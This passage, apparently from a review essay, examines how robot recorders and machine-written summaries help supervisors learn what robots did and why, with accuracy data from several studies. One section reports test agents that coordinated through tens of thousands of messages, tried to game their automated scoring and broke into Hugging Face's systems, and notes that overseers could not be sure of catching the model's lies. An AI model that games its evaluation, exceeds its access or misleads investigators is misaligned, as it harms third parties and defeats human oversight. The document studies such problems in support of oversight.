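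The one-second delay was deliberate too. Uber told the NTSB it had worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software relied on the operator. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds until about one second before the impact.

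The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its operators ineffectively. Investigators could not have learned either of these things from a sensor log. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even if that would only soften the impact.

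According to the IEEE Standards Association, driverless cars had only simple recorders, whose data showed investigators what went wrong but not why. That description doesn't fit the Tempe car, which had no ethical black box but did have its developer's detailed logs. The case counts against the claim that accidents are nearly impossible to investigate without a standard recorder, but it supports the view that investigators need internal data. They had such data because the car was a test vehicle and Uber gave them the logs, along with a playback of the sensor output. The buyer of a household robot can't assume that its manufacturer stores similar data or would hand it over.

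Tempe also shows how much the recording rate matters. The 2022 draft suggests one entry every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors. At that rate, a recorder would have made at most three entries in the last 5.6 seconds, and most of the changes in classification would have fallen between them.

### What IEEE 7001 asks for

IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), also known as IEEE 7001, turns part of this argument into requirements that an assessor can check. It sets separate levels for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft's levels for investigators of robot accidents in shortened form:

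| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
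| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

A robot that meets one level also meets all those below it. When Winfield and colleagues described the 2022 draft, robots in general had no standard format that would satisfy level 3, and the draft was meant to provide one. The exoskeleton investigators wanted a way to plot the data and play them back, which is in effect level 5.

The standard does not require every robot to carry a recorder. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for any of the five groups, and level 1 for users requires only a manual that explains how the robot will behave. Winfield and colleagues would base any further requirements on the risk of harm. In their invented examples, a talking teddy bear reaches level 2 for investigators and a hospital vacuum cleaner needs level 3.

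As Winfield and colleagues describe them, the higher levels for users require a robot that can explain its previous action or say what it would do in a given situation. None of their descriptions requires an account of what the robot did all day, which a supervisor who has been away would want first.

### What a daily supervisor gets from a raw log

Critics can object that a recorder helps experts after an accident but does little for the person who checks a robot's work every evening. The exoskeleton exercise supports this objection. Two people investigating only one case struggled to read the data, so a supervisor with hundreds of episodes to review would make little progress.

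The aviation model also depends on somebody noticing the accident. A crash ends the recording, which preserves the plane's last hours of data, but a household robot that leaves a knife in the fridge keeps working and recording over old data. If its recorder held 24 hours of data and someone cut a hand on the knife two days later, the record of the robot putting it there would be gone.

A supervisor who reads a short account instead of the raw log can check that account only if the log survives. The group that drafted IEEE 7001 debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation in context. Winfield and colleagues report that some of the discussion concerned the risk that a system's own interpretation of events would introduce bias or error. In the Tempe crash, a narrative log made from the software's last classification would have described a bicycle in the car's lane,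 while the video showed a woman on foot, pushing a bicycle.

Software could write the supervisor's account from the recorder's data, so nobody would have to read raw logs every day. The supervisor could check the data whenever a sentence looked wrong or the stakes were high. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a recorder could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but note in their 2022 draft that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way flow of data. A separate computer that read a copy of the data and sent nothing back to the robot would avoid that problem.

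A supervisor can check only what the recorder stored. A robot can open a fridge, put a knife inside and close the door in less than ten seconds, so a camera that saves one image every ten seconds might never show the knife. The motor readings would show that the arm moved and the gripper opened, but not what the gripper was holding.

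## The case for reasons, and whether "what" can be separated from "why"

Suppose a recorder has stored every detail of how the robot carried the knife to the fridge, including the camera images, the angles of the arm and the moment the gripper opened. The supervisor now knows what the robot did, but she still has to decide what to change. People who put reasons first argue that she can't decide well until she knows why the robot did it.

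### One movement, three corrections

The robot may have made an error, for example because its vision software misidentified the fridge as the cupboard where knives belong. It may have taken a sensible detour because it needed an empty gripper to pick up the apple. Or it may have pursued the wrong goal. If its training rewarded only a clear worktop, it could put a knife in any space with a door.

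The images and joint angles could be identical in all three cases, but each case needs a different correction. A vision error needs better recognition software. A detour may need only one more step, where the robot takes the knife out again. If the goal is wrong, someone has to change it, and a narrower fix could make things worse. A robot that has learned to clear worktops might respond to a ban on knives in the fridge by putting them in the oven.

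*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) lists similar options for an operator who understands why a machine failed: try again, train the software further, or report a bug to the manufacturer. Han and colleagues cite the psychologist Bertram Malle for the point that reasons also help people predict behaviour, especially behaviour that is hard to interpret.

A defender of action records can reply that with more records, a supervisor could often tell the three cases apart. Suppose she looks through thirty episodes. If knives go into the fridge only when the robot needs its gripper for something else, this is probably a detour. If mugs and tea towels end up there too, the problem is more likely the goal. If it happens only in poor light, she should suspect the vision software. But this method needs many similar episodes, and after an injury nobody wants to let more of them happen.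 It also can't separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every recorded situation.

### Four kinds of answer to "why"

The question "Why did the robot put the knife in the fridge?" has at least four kinds of answer, and it is easy to give one kind when the person asking wanted another.

| Kind of answer | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the controller | The planner's search found the fridge before any other place to put the knife | Examine the software, or change its inputs and see whether the action changes |
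| Goal | The robot was working towards a chilled slice of apple in the bin | Read the goal from the planner, or infer it from behaviour in many situations |
| Justification | The fridge door kept the knife out of a toddler's sight | Ask whether this is true and whether it is a good enough reason |
| Rationalization | "I put it somewhere safe while I dealt with the apple" | Its fit with the scene can be checked, but it was not read off the process that caused the action |

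A justification can be true and still have had no influence on the robot. Donald Davidson made the same point about people in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Someone can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. A supervisor who wants to stop the robot from repeating a mistake therefore needs to know the mistake's cause or the robot's goal, and a good justification may distract her from both.

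Goals are easiest to find when engineers have written them down. Han and colleagues describe a system by Kaptein and colleagues that arranges goals in a tree, with a belief attached to each branch. The system can explain an action by citing its goal ("to free the gripper") or a belief ("because the gripper was full"), and adults significantly preferred explanations that cited goals. A neural network trained by reward contains no such tree. Its engineers know which reward they chose, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the reward during training.

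### Explanations modelled on what people say

Ehsan and colleagues deliberately produce rationalizations. Their software explains a machine's action as a person might explain doing the same thing. They observe that people are not always fully conscious of their own reasons and may come up with plausible ones when pressed, but that listeners still accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind.

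They tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river by jumping between logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a remark. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that produces a sentence to suit a given situation and move. They then trained a neural network to produce such a sentence from the move and the layout of the game before and after it.

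To measure accuracy, Ehsan and colleagues held back a fifth of the examples and checked whether the network's sentence matched the rule the grammar had used. It matched 77.7% of the time on maps with 25% obstacles, 68.7% on maps with 50%, and 80.0% on maps with 75%. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time.

These percentages measure how well the network reproduced the kind of remark that human players make. They don't measure how well its sentences describe the decision process of the program that plays the game, because the method uses no information about that process. If another program made the same move for a completely different reason, the network would produce the same sentence. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this and give up some accuracy in exchange for explanations that are quick and easy to understand. They suggest adding other methods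 where accuracy matters more.

Fifty-three adults watched videos of three robots that made identical moves while fetching food in an imaginary emergency. One robot rationalized its moves, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot most satisfying. One participant felt able to get into its mind, although its sentences came from a model built from human players' remarks.

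This gives a supervisor reason for caution. A sentence about a car on the left may accurately describe the scene and help her follow the action. But if she has to choose between repairing the vision software and changing the goal, a plausible sentence could lead her to the wrong choice and make her more confident in it. Ehsan and colleagues planned to study how inaccurate rationalizations could become before people lost confidence in them.

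### Whether "what" has to come first

DeChant and Bauer write that a basic narrative of what a robot does is "in some ways a prerequisite" to understanding why the robot does it. They don't specify which ways, and the claim is more convincing in some ways than in others.

It is hard to dispute that people must know an event occurred before they can ask why. But a householder needs only one fact to ask why a knife is in the fridge, and she could also learn it by opening the fridge. Someone can even understand why a machine behaves as it does before there is any event to explain. An engineer who had read the Uber car's code before the Tempe crash could have found the rule that erased an object's earlier positions, and would then have known which kinds of event to look for in the logs.

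The claim also works as a point about procedure. Accident investigators ask what happened before they ask why, since an explanation of something that never happened is useless. In practice they go back and forth between the two questions, because each guess about the reason determines which records they open next. A supervisor who suspects the vision software will check how it labelled the fridge, while one who suspects the robot's goal will look for other objects in odd places.

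The claim is weaker as a point about concepts, because many ordinary descriptions of an action already include a reason. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, filling a house's tank and, because someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people who live there. For Anscombe, these are four descriptions of one action. If the man doesn't know about the poison, he pumps the water intentionally but does not intentionally poison anyone. In a similar example from Davidson, someone flips a switch, lights up a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler.

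The robot's action, too, can be described in several ways, as opening its gripper above a shelf, putting the knife in the fridge, putting the knife away, or hiding the knife. Images and motor data can confirm that the gripper opened and that the knife ended up in the fridge. But "put away" implies that the robot was returning the knife to its proper place, and "hid" implies that it was keeping the knife from someone. Anyone who uses either verb in a narrative log has partly answered "why", perhaps without noticing.

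Raw logs can settle some of these choices. A robot "released" an object if its software ordered the gripper to open and "dropped" it if not, and a log of motor commands would show whether the order was given. Motor commands can't distinguish putting an object away from hiding it. Telling those apart takes evidence about the robot's goal, such as whether it behaves differently when someone is watching.

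An account could avoid the problem by reporting movements, contacts and results, and labelling any statement of purpose as an inference. But it would be longer and duller, and DeChant and Bauer want accounts that people can read quickly. Even their example summary "throw out a chilled piece of apple" includes a purpose, since "throw out" means more than "let go above a bin". Their planner records also include purposes, because they list what the robot intended to do.

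Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. When a language model writes "I put the knife away" from a robot's video, it is describing the robot from the outside, as anyone with the same video could. It lacks the kind of knowledge Anscombe described, even though it uses "I".

### Explaining failures from a summary

Some researchers have built the step from "what" to "why" into software. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, describe a system that summarises a robot's experience and then asks a language model, GPT-4, what went wrong. The summary has three levels:

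- **Sensor level:** a description of each moment, listing the relevant objects, their states and positions, what the gripper holds, and any sounds.
- **Event level:** captions for the moments when something changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a part of its task.
- **Subgoal level:** what the robot observed at the end of each part of the task.

GPT-4 first judges whether the robot achieved each subgoal. When it finds a failure, it receives the history of events up to that moment and explains the cause. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, it compares the plan with the final state of the room to find a mistake in the plan.

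In one episode, a robot is supposed to boil water. At 44 seconds it tries to put the pot on the stove, but its gripper is empty. The event captions include the sound of something falling at 36 seconds, while the robot was on its way to the stove, so GPT-4 concludes that the robot dropped the pot then. A summary that covered only the end of each subgoal would show the empty gripper but not the fall.

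Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 failures in a simulated home and 30 with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. An execution failure is an action that goes wrong, and a planning failure is a plan that was wrong from the start.

| What GPT-4 worked from | Simulation, execution | Simulation, planning | Real arm, execution | Real arm, planning |
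|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary, checked subgoal by subgoal | 88.4% | 84.2% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Subgoal level only | 76.7% | 71.9% | 56.3% | 71.4% |
| Full summary, without the subgoal check | 46.5% | 61.4% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| A language model's own summary of the sensor level | 55.8% | 57.9% | 37.5% | 64.3% |
| Full summary without sound | Not reported | Not reported | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| General-purpose image captions | Not reported | Not reported | 6.3% | 35.7% |

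The results show that a summary's content matters a great deal, but not that a summary is better than the raw log, because none of the tests removed the summary altogether. General-purpose captions such as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen" omitted the facts that explained the failure. A summary that a language model wrote freely did better than those captions, but on execution failures it still scored more than 30 points lower than the full summary. In one case it mentioned that the robot had tried to pick up an egg and that its gripper stayed empty, but omitted the reason, which was that the fridge was closed. A short, fluent account may therefore be a poor basis for an explanation, because the writer may cut the cause before anyone knows that it is the cause.

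The figures for the real arm are rough. The percentages are consistent with 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so one case changes a result by six or seven percentage points. In the simulation, the system received perfect information about which objects were present and their states, which no household robot has.

The explanations helped GPT-4 repair failed plans. With an explanation, its new plan completed the task in 79.1% of simulated execution failures and 80.7% of planning failures, compared with 41.9% and 56.1% without one. When a cup was blocking the coffee machine, for instance, the system with an explanation moved the cup first, while the system without one repeated the original plan. This supports the people who put reasons first, although the reasons here came from a record of events.

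These reasons are also limited. "The robot dropped the pot" explains why the water did not boil, but not why the gripper lost its hold, and Liu and colleagues say that their system is less effective for failures in low-level control. Their experiments had few deeper causes to find, because the researchers inserted the simulated failures by hand and a person steered the real arm by remote control to imitate a robot. The pot fell because a researcher decided that it should, which no summary of the robot's experience could have revealed.

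The system's summaries also depend on knowing the goal in advance. To keep them short, the software describes only objects in the robot's plan and objects close to those. If the robot knocked over a vase unrelated to the plan, the microphone might pick up the crash, but the vase might not appear in the summary.

A later paper, *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, also explains a failure from the key events that led up to it, and it uses REFLECT as a baseline. The robot had no microphone, however, so REFLECT had to work without sound. In REFLECT's own tests, removing sound had lowered its score on real execution failures by nearly 19 points.

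### Reasons added to old recordings

Most recordings of robots don't include reasons for the robots' actions. *PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds them afterwards with a method called ARC. ARC starts with DROID, a large collection of episodes in which people steered robot arms by remote control. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task instruction and the video, describes what happens and selects important frames. A second model, GPT-5.5, then writes a paragraph for each selected frame, explaining why the next action makes sense and what it should achieve. This produced about 1.2 million paragraphs for roughly 75,000 episodes.

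In one episode, the arm puts a marker pen into a pot. According to the paragraph for an early frame, the pen is still separate from the pot, so the gripper should approach it carefully and grasp it without tipping it over.

This method also describes events before giving reasons for them. Gemini's instructions tell it not to assume that the robot followed the obvious plan. It must write that an object slid or dragged unless the object visibly left the surface, which keeps some guesswork about purpose out of the description.

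Puthumanaillam and colleagues use the paragraphs to train robots. They report that the success rates of two robot controllers rose by 46.8 and 50.0 percentage points on simulated tasks designed to require reasoning. On physical robots, one of the controllers improved by 82.2 points.

But a reason can be useful for training without being the reason for the original movement. As an account of the episode, GPT-5.5's paragraph is a rationalization, because the model inferred a sensible purpose from the instruction, the images and the description of the episode, without access to what produced the movement. In DROID, a person moved the robot by remote control. That operator may have approached the pen from the right out of habit or because her wrist was tired, and GPT-5.5 would still have written that the robot should avoid bumping the pot.

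The trained robots are a different case because they receive a new paragraph as they work, before they act, so the reason it gives could be one of the causes of the action. Researchers can test this by changing the reason and seeing whether the action changes too. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that one controller, π0.5, at first chose nearly the same movements even when the paragraph contradicted them. Someone reading its stated reasons would have learned little about what moved the arm. The researchers then replaced about 5% of the training paragraphs with contradictory ones, such as an instruction not to grasp the target, and penalised the controller if it still came close to the original movement. A second controller with a larger language component already responded to conflicting paragraphs without this extra training.

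Even then, the paragraphs would make a poor record for a supervisor. The controller also acts on camera images, so the text is at most part of the cause of the robot's movements. In one demonstration, a new paragraph arrived about once a second while the controller ran at 15 steps a second, so some movements followed reasons that were already out of date. Before the robot uses a paragraph, software checks things like its length, its opening words and whether it contains digits, but not whether it is true.

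The instructions also tell the model never to mention past failures, slips or drops. If the robot loses its grip on a cup, the next paragraph should describe where the cup is now and how to pick it up again. That may help the robot recover, but a supervisor who read the paragraphs in the evening could fail to learn that the cup fell.

### An inquiry into software agents

Software agents often leave more evidence of their reasoning than robots do, because many of them write out their thoughts as they work. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators examined such evidence after OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that studies the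 risks of advanced AI, and the third, who works for the non-profit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

The records showed much of what the agents had done. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam, 2026) reports that agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that hundreds of the agents took part in the attack.

The motive took more interpretation. Shivam reports that the agents were trying to get around the automated scoring of their test and did not set out to attack Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring. The investigators could use what the agents had written about their aims, but a written aim can be a rationalization or an attempt to persuade another agent.

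The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have caught any lies.

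The technology site The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and how their reasoning developed. In a separate analysis of root causes, they would then check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The agents' messages alone could not show this, because an agent can state an aim without knowing how its training produced it.

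## How accurate machine-written accounts of robot actions are

A supervisor who relies on written accounts needs to know how often they are wrong. The earliest measurements were made in a simulator in 2022, and later ones used real robots and much larger models. In all of them, accuracy depends heavily on the information the software had.

### From camera images to a sentence

Each of the four stages that DeChant and Bauer distinguish involves choices that affect accuracy:

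1. Choose what to remember. Designers pick the kinds of information, such as images, sounds or planned steps, and the software picks individual items, such as one image in every hundred.
2. Store it, either as ordinary files or in a neural network that learns to hold memories.
3. Retrieve the items that matter for a particular summary or question.
4. Summarise them, either by copying selected lines from the record or by writing new text.

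Lines copied from a robot's record are as accurate as the record itself, although a poor selection can still mislead. Software that writes new text, as DeChant and Bauer's does, can compress several steps into one phrase, but it can also describe things that never happened.

The 2023 model by DeChant and colleagues turns images and a question into an answer. Each image first goes through the image-recognition part of CLIP, a network already trained on captioned pictures. CLIP divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid and describes each cell with 2,048 numbers, or 100,352 in total. A small "bridge" network condenses these to 768 numbers. The language model, T5, also represents each piece of text as 768 numbers, so it can process images and words together. It receives one list of numbers for each image and one for each piece of the question, then generates the answer piece by piece.

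The model doesn't compare the finished sentence with the images. T5 writes the words its training has made probable, so it can produce a fluent sentence about an object it has misidentified. Small objects caused many of the model's errors, especially in unfamiliar rooms.

### Fifty summaries checked by hand

In a 2022 experiment, DeChant and Bauer compared summaries made from different inputs, some of which were planner records or primitive moves that software had inferred from video. For each input, they checked 50 randomly chosen one-sentence summaries for errors. The table gives percentages, and one summary can contain several errors.

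| Input | No errors | Wrong action | Wrong object | Wrong place | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner record | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Primitive moves | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner record inferred from video | 54 | 10 | 8 | 38 | 4 |
| Primitive moves inferred from video | 46 | 8 | 28 | 48 | 4 |
| Video alone | 38 | 4 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Video and planner record | 56 | 4 | 14 | 34 | 0 |
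| Video and primitive moves | 52 | 0 | 20 | 22 | 10 |

The fairest comparison is between 98% and 54%, because T5 wrote the summaries in both cases. Accuracy fell by 44 percentage points when software had to work out the robot's steps from images. The 56% for video and planner record together is not directly comparable with the 98% for the planner record alone, because it came from a smaller network that DeChant and Bauer trained from scratch, whereas T5 had already been trained on a large body of text.

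Fifty summaries are a small sample, so with 49 correct, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 89% and 99.9%. Inferring a planner record first gave eight more correct summaries than summarising video directly, and chance could explain some of that difference. The breakdown of errors for video alone accounts for at most 28 of the 31 faulty summaries.

None of the four error types in these checks covers omissions, so the seven-word summary of the chilled-apple episode could pass as error-free even though it leaves out the knife in the fridge. When T5 had to write more detailed, step-by-step descriptions from the planner record, it added details that the record did not contain. Most were plausible for a simulated kitchen, but many were wrong.

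### Why 98% is too optimistic

The 98% figure measures how well T5 turned a plan into a sentence. It also measures how well the summaries matched what happened, but only because planned actions always succeed in ALFRED's simulator.

Suppose that a physical robot carries out each step as planned 99% of the time, that a task has twelve steps, and that any failed step makes the summary false. If T5 still words 98% of the plans correctly, the share of true summaries is:

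0.99¹² × 0.98 ≈ 0.87

Most of the false summaries would then describe tasks that went wrong, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to know about.

Even a true 98% would leave her with regular errors. Suppose that she reads 50 summaries a day and that errors are independent, so that one false summary makes another neither more nor less likely:

- Expected number of false summaries: 50 × 0.02 = 1
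- Chance of a day with none: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

If 98% of summaries are correct, a supervisor who receives 50 a day should expect one false summary a day, with nothing to show which one it is. To find it, she might have to compare all 50 with the recordings. If only 54% were correct, she would get 23 false summaries a day, and at 38% she would get 31. For a 95% chance of a day with no false summaries, about 99.9% would have to be correct.

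Real errors probably aren't independent. If the software mistakes a particular mug for a bowl, it may do so every time the robot washes that mug. At 98% accuracy, the average would still be one false summary a day, but the errors would cluster, so more days would have none and some would have far more than one.

### Why a high score can accompany a wrong object

The 2023 model used only video to write long summaries, which are narrative logs of every planned step. DeChant and colleagues tested it on new episodes, both in rooms from its training and in unfamiliar rooms. It got 85.0% of the long summaries exactly right in familiar rooms but only 47.5% in unfamiliar ones. The summaries from unfamiliar rooms still averaged 0.88 on BLEU and 0.92 on ROUGE, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

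These figures measure different things:

- Exact match is the share of texts that are identical to a reference text, in this case the planner's steps in plain English.
- BLEU measures how much of the machine's text also appears in the reference. A text loses points for extra or different words.
- ROUGE measures how much of the reference also appears in the machine's text. A text loses points for missing words.

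BLEU normally compares single words and runs of two, three and four words. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares that match, then for a text as long as its reference:

BLEU = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

The chilled-apple episode shows how little one wrong object affects this score. Its twelve steps, written as "go to the countertop, pick up the knife" and so on, come to 53 words, and "knife" appears twice. Suppose that a model writes "spoon" both times and gets everything else right:

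| Length of run | Matching runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 51 of 53 | 96.2% |
| 2 words | 48 of 52 | 92.3% |
| 3 words | 45 of 51 | 88.2% |
| 4 words | 42 of 50 | 84.0% |

The BLEU score is 0.90, and the ROUGE score for single words is 0.96. Both are higher than the 2023 model's averages in unfamiliar rooms, but a supervisor who read this account would not know there was a knife in the fridge. Most of the matching words come from phrases such as "go to the", which appear in almost every episode.

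One of DeChant and colleagues' tests shows the same problem more starkly. They left five common objects out of both the summary training and the question training, then asked the model to summarise episodes in which the robot handled those objects. The model never named them, so none of its long summaries was exactly right, yet in unfamiliar rooms these summaries still averaged a BLEU score of 0.70. When the model was trained to answer questions about the objects, but not to summarise episodes involving them, 30.2% of its long summaries in unfamiliar rooms were exactly right.

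Exact match is too strict in other cases. If the apple is on the counter, "go to the counter" is as true as "go to the apple", but it counts as an error if the reference says "apple". So the share of accurate summaries in unfamiliar rooms was probably somewhat higher than 47.5%.

An accurate text can also get BLEU and ROUGE scores that are too low. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues trained a model to describe a robot's next action before the robot carried it out. In one example, the model wrote "move" where the reference had "place". The two words meant much the same there, but both measures treat them as different. A better test for supervision would check separately whether the account has the right object, action and location, as DeChant and Bauer did by hand in 2022.

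### Asking the same model again

A supervisor who doubts a summary can ask questions about it. DeChant and colleagues tested the 2023 model on several kinds of question. They also trained a version that received the same set of images for every episode, so that it could learn only which answers were common. Any score above that version's reflects what the model learned from the video. The figures are for unfamiliar rooms:

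| Question or request | With the right video | With the same images every time |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a fork? | 90.7% | 63.6% |
| Did you go to the desk? | 89.2% | 53.3% |
| What did you do just before…? | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| What did you do just after…? | 81.5% | 34.9% |
| Narrate what you did | 47.5% | 0% |

Household tasks are predictable enough that a model can often guess what came before or after a step without seeing it. DeChant and colleagues dropped one type of question, which asked whether one action happened at any time before another, because the version of the model without useful video answered over 80% of them correctly. Such guesses are least likely to be right when a robot does something unusual, which is when a supervisor most needs an accurate account.

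Another hundred questions were about things the robot had never done, so the correct answer was always no. Fifty were about ordinary chores that do not occur in ALFRED, such as "did you water the plants?", and fifty were about things no household robot would do, such as "did you learn German?" The model got 83% of the ordinary questions right in familiar rooms and 86% in unfamiliar ones. For the absurd questions, the figures were 64% and 76%.

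At those rates, a supervisor who asked about 20 chores the robot had not done would be told that it had done about three of them. If she relied on those answers, those three chores would be left undone. The test was small and covered only one trained model. The correct answer was always "no", so a program that gave only that answer would have scored 100%. The test therefore shows how often the model made up an action, but not whether it would recognise an unfamiliar chore the robot had done.

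Asking a model questions is also a weak check on a summary that the same model wrote. In one episode, the robot moved a book, which the model mistook for a pen. According to its short summary, the robot put two pens on the desk, and its long summary began with the robot picking up a pen. When the researchers asked what the robot did just before a later step, the model answered "put the pen on the desk". A supervisor might take this answer as confirmation of the summaries, but all three statements probably came from the same misreading of the images.

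DeChant and colleagues found that when the model left an object out of its answer to a simple "just after" question, its long summary of the same episode lacked the same object 72.5% of the time. For questions about whether an object was present, the overlap was only 5% to 6%, but those questions also covered objects that the robot saw and never touched, which a summary would not mention. An independent check needs a different source of evidence, such as the images, a reading from the gripper or a person who looks in the room.

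### A real robot in a real home

The results from 2022 and 2023 are first measurements, made in a simulator with a small range of chores and objects and with a language model that is tiny by current standards. RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, ran on Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in a home environment. The robot carried out four chores by itself: putting a cup in the sink, microwaving food, hanging up a hat and collecting dirty clothes. The researchers rearranged the room to provoke failures. They report 70 attempts with 76 failures, although their breakdown by chore adds up to 73.

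RONAR first reduces the recording to key events. It keeps a running total of how much the camera image and the robot's joints have changed, and saves a moment whenever the total passes a threshold or the robot starts a new step of its plan. It then writes a description of each saved moment, covering nearby objects, the position of the robot's parts, and progress through the plan. A language model, GPT-4o, turns these descriptions into a narration.

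At the threshold the researchers used, RONAR saved an average of 30 moments out of about 1,018. Only 62% of failures had a saved moment within 1.5 seconds of them. A much lower threshold saved 251 moments and raised the share to 74%. RONAR may still be able to report a failure when it misses the moment itself, because a later image may show the result, such as a dropped cup on the floor. But a brief slip could be lost at the first of DeChant and Bauer's four stages, before the language model writes anything.

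Human experts compared RONAR's failure analyses with their own notes. RONAR was about 11% better at anticipating and explaining failures than REFLECT, which had to work without sound. Adding the plan and readings from the robot's joints to the camera images made RONAR 50% better at identifying when a failure happened and 19% better at explaining it. This fits the 2022 result that video alone was the weakest input. RONAR missed some failures that people could easily see, and the researchers tested it on only one robot in one home.

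### Where accuracy stands now

Newer tests use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. The most extensive, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), tests only whether models can tell if a robot succeeded. This is far less than a full account, but a model must judge success correctly to write a reliable account such as "put the apple in the bowl". *FailBench* tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 collections. About three quarters of the failures were not staged.

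The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. Guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, so it was wrong about once in four judgements. GPT-4o scored 0.69.

The choice of measure also affects how accurate a model appears. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to analyse robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the test cases were failures. In Navasardyan and colleagues' sample from the same source, the model recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, was therefore about 53%, little better than guessing.

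Special training has not solved the problem. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model called *Guardian* on failures they created by altering recordings of successful robot movements. When Navasardyan and colleagues retested it, Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85 on two collections from its own developers but averaged only 0.63 across all the collections. Each of the five specialist models they tested did slightly worse than the general model it was built from. A good result on a developer's own test may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will describe robots in other settings.

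Models did well when they could tell the outcome by seeing which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 judgements but introduced errors in 160 that had been right.

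Navasardyan and colleagues also found a tendency to assume success when the images were unclear. In one recording from Liu and colleagues' REFLECT experiments, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the apple is not visible in any later frame. Another model, Gemma 4, judged the attempt a success and wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Three cameras filmed a different robot task, picking up grapes. The grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one view but were on the table in the other two, and Gemma 4 reported that the robot was holding them. Navasardyan and colleagues read only some of Gemma 4's reasoning, without a fixed procedure, so these examples do not show how common such errors are.

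Telling a model what the robot was supposed to do can make its account less accurate. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a progress score at each moment. The model wrote a short program that gave higher scores when the image changed more, so any movement counted as progress. Similarly, if software is given the robot's original order when it writes a report for a supervisor, the report may say that the robot carried out the order when it did not.

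Memmel and colleagues address this problem by separating description from judgement. Their method first lists the objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant. A model that has not been given the instruction then describes what the robot does with them, and a final step compares the description with the instruction. The separation helped only when the model had the list of objects. The researchers scored each version of the method on how well it ranked good, poor and failed attempts, from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A version with a clear definition of success but no separation scored 0.561. When the model had neither the instruction nor the list, the score fell to 0.457 because descriptions left out objects that mattered. With the list, it rose to 0.626.

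More capable models do better with this method. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.734 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.714. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.734 means about 87% of pairs of attempts were in the right order. Memmel and colleagues still report occasional invented details. Their method can also use as few as eight evenly spaced images. In a two-minute episode, these would be about 17 seconds apart, so the method could miss a short action such as putting a knife in the fridge.

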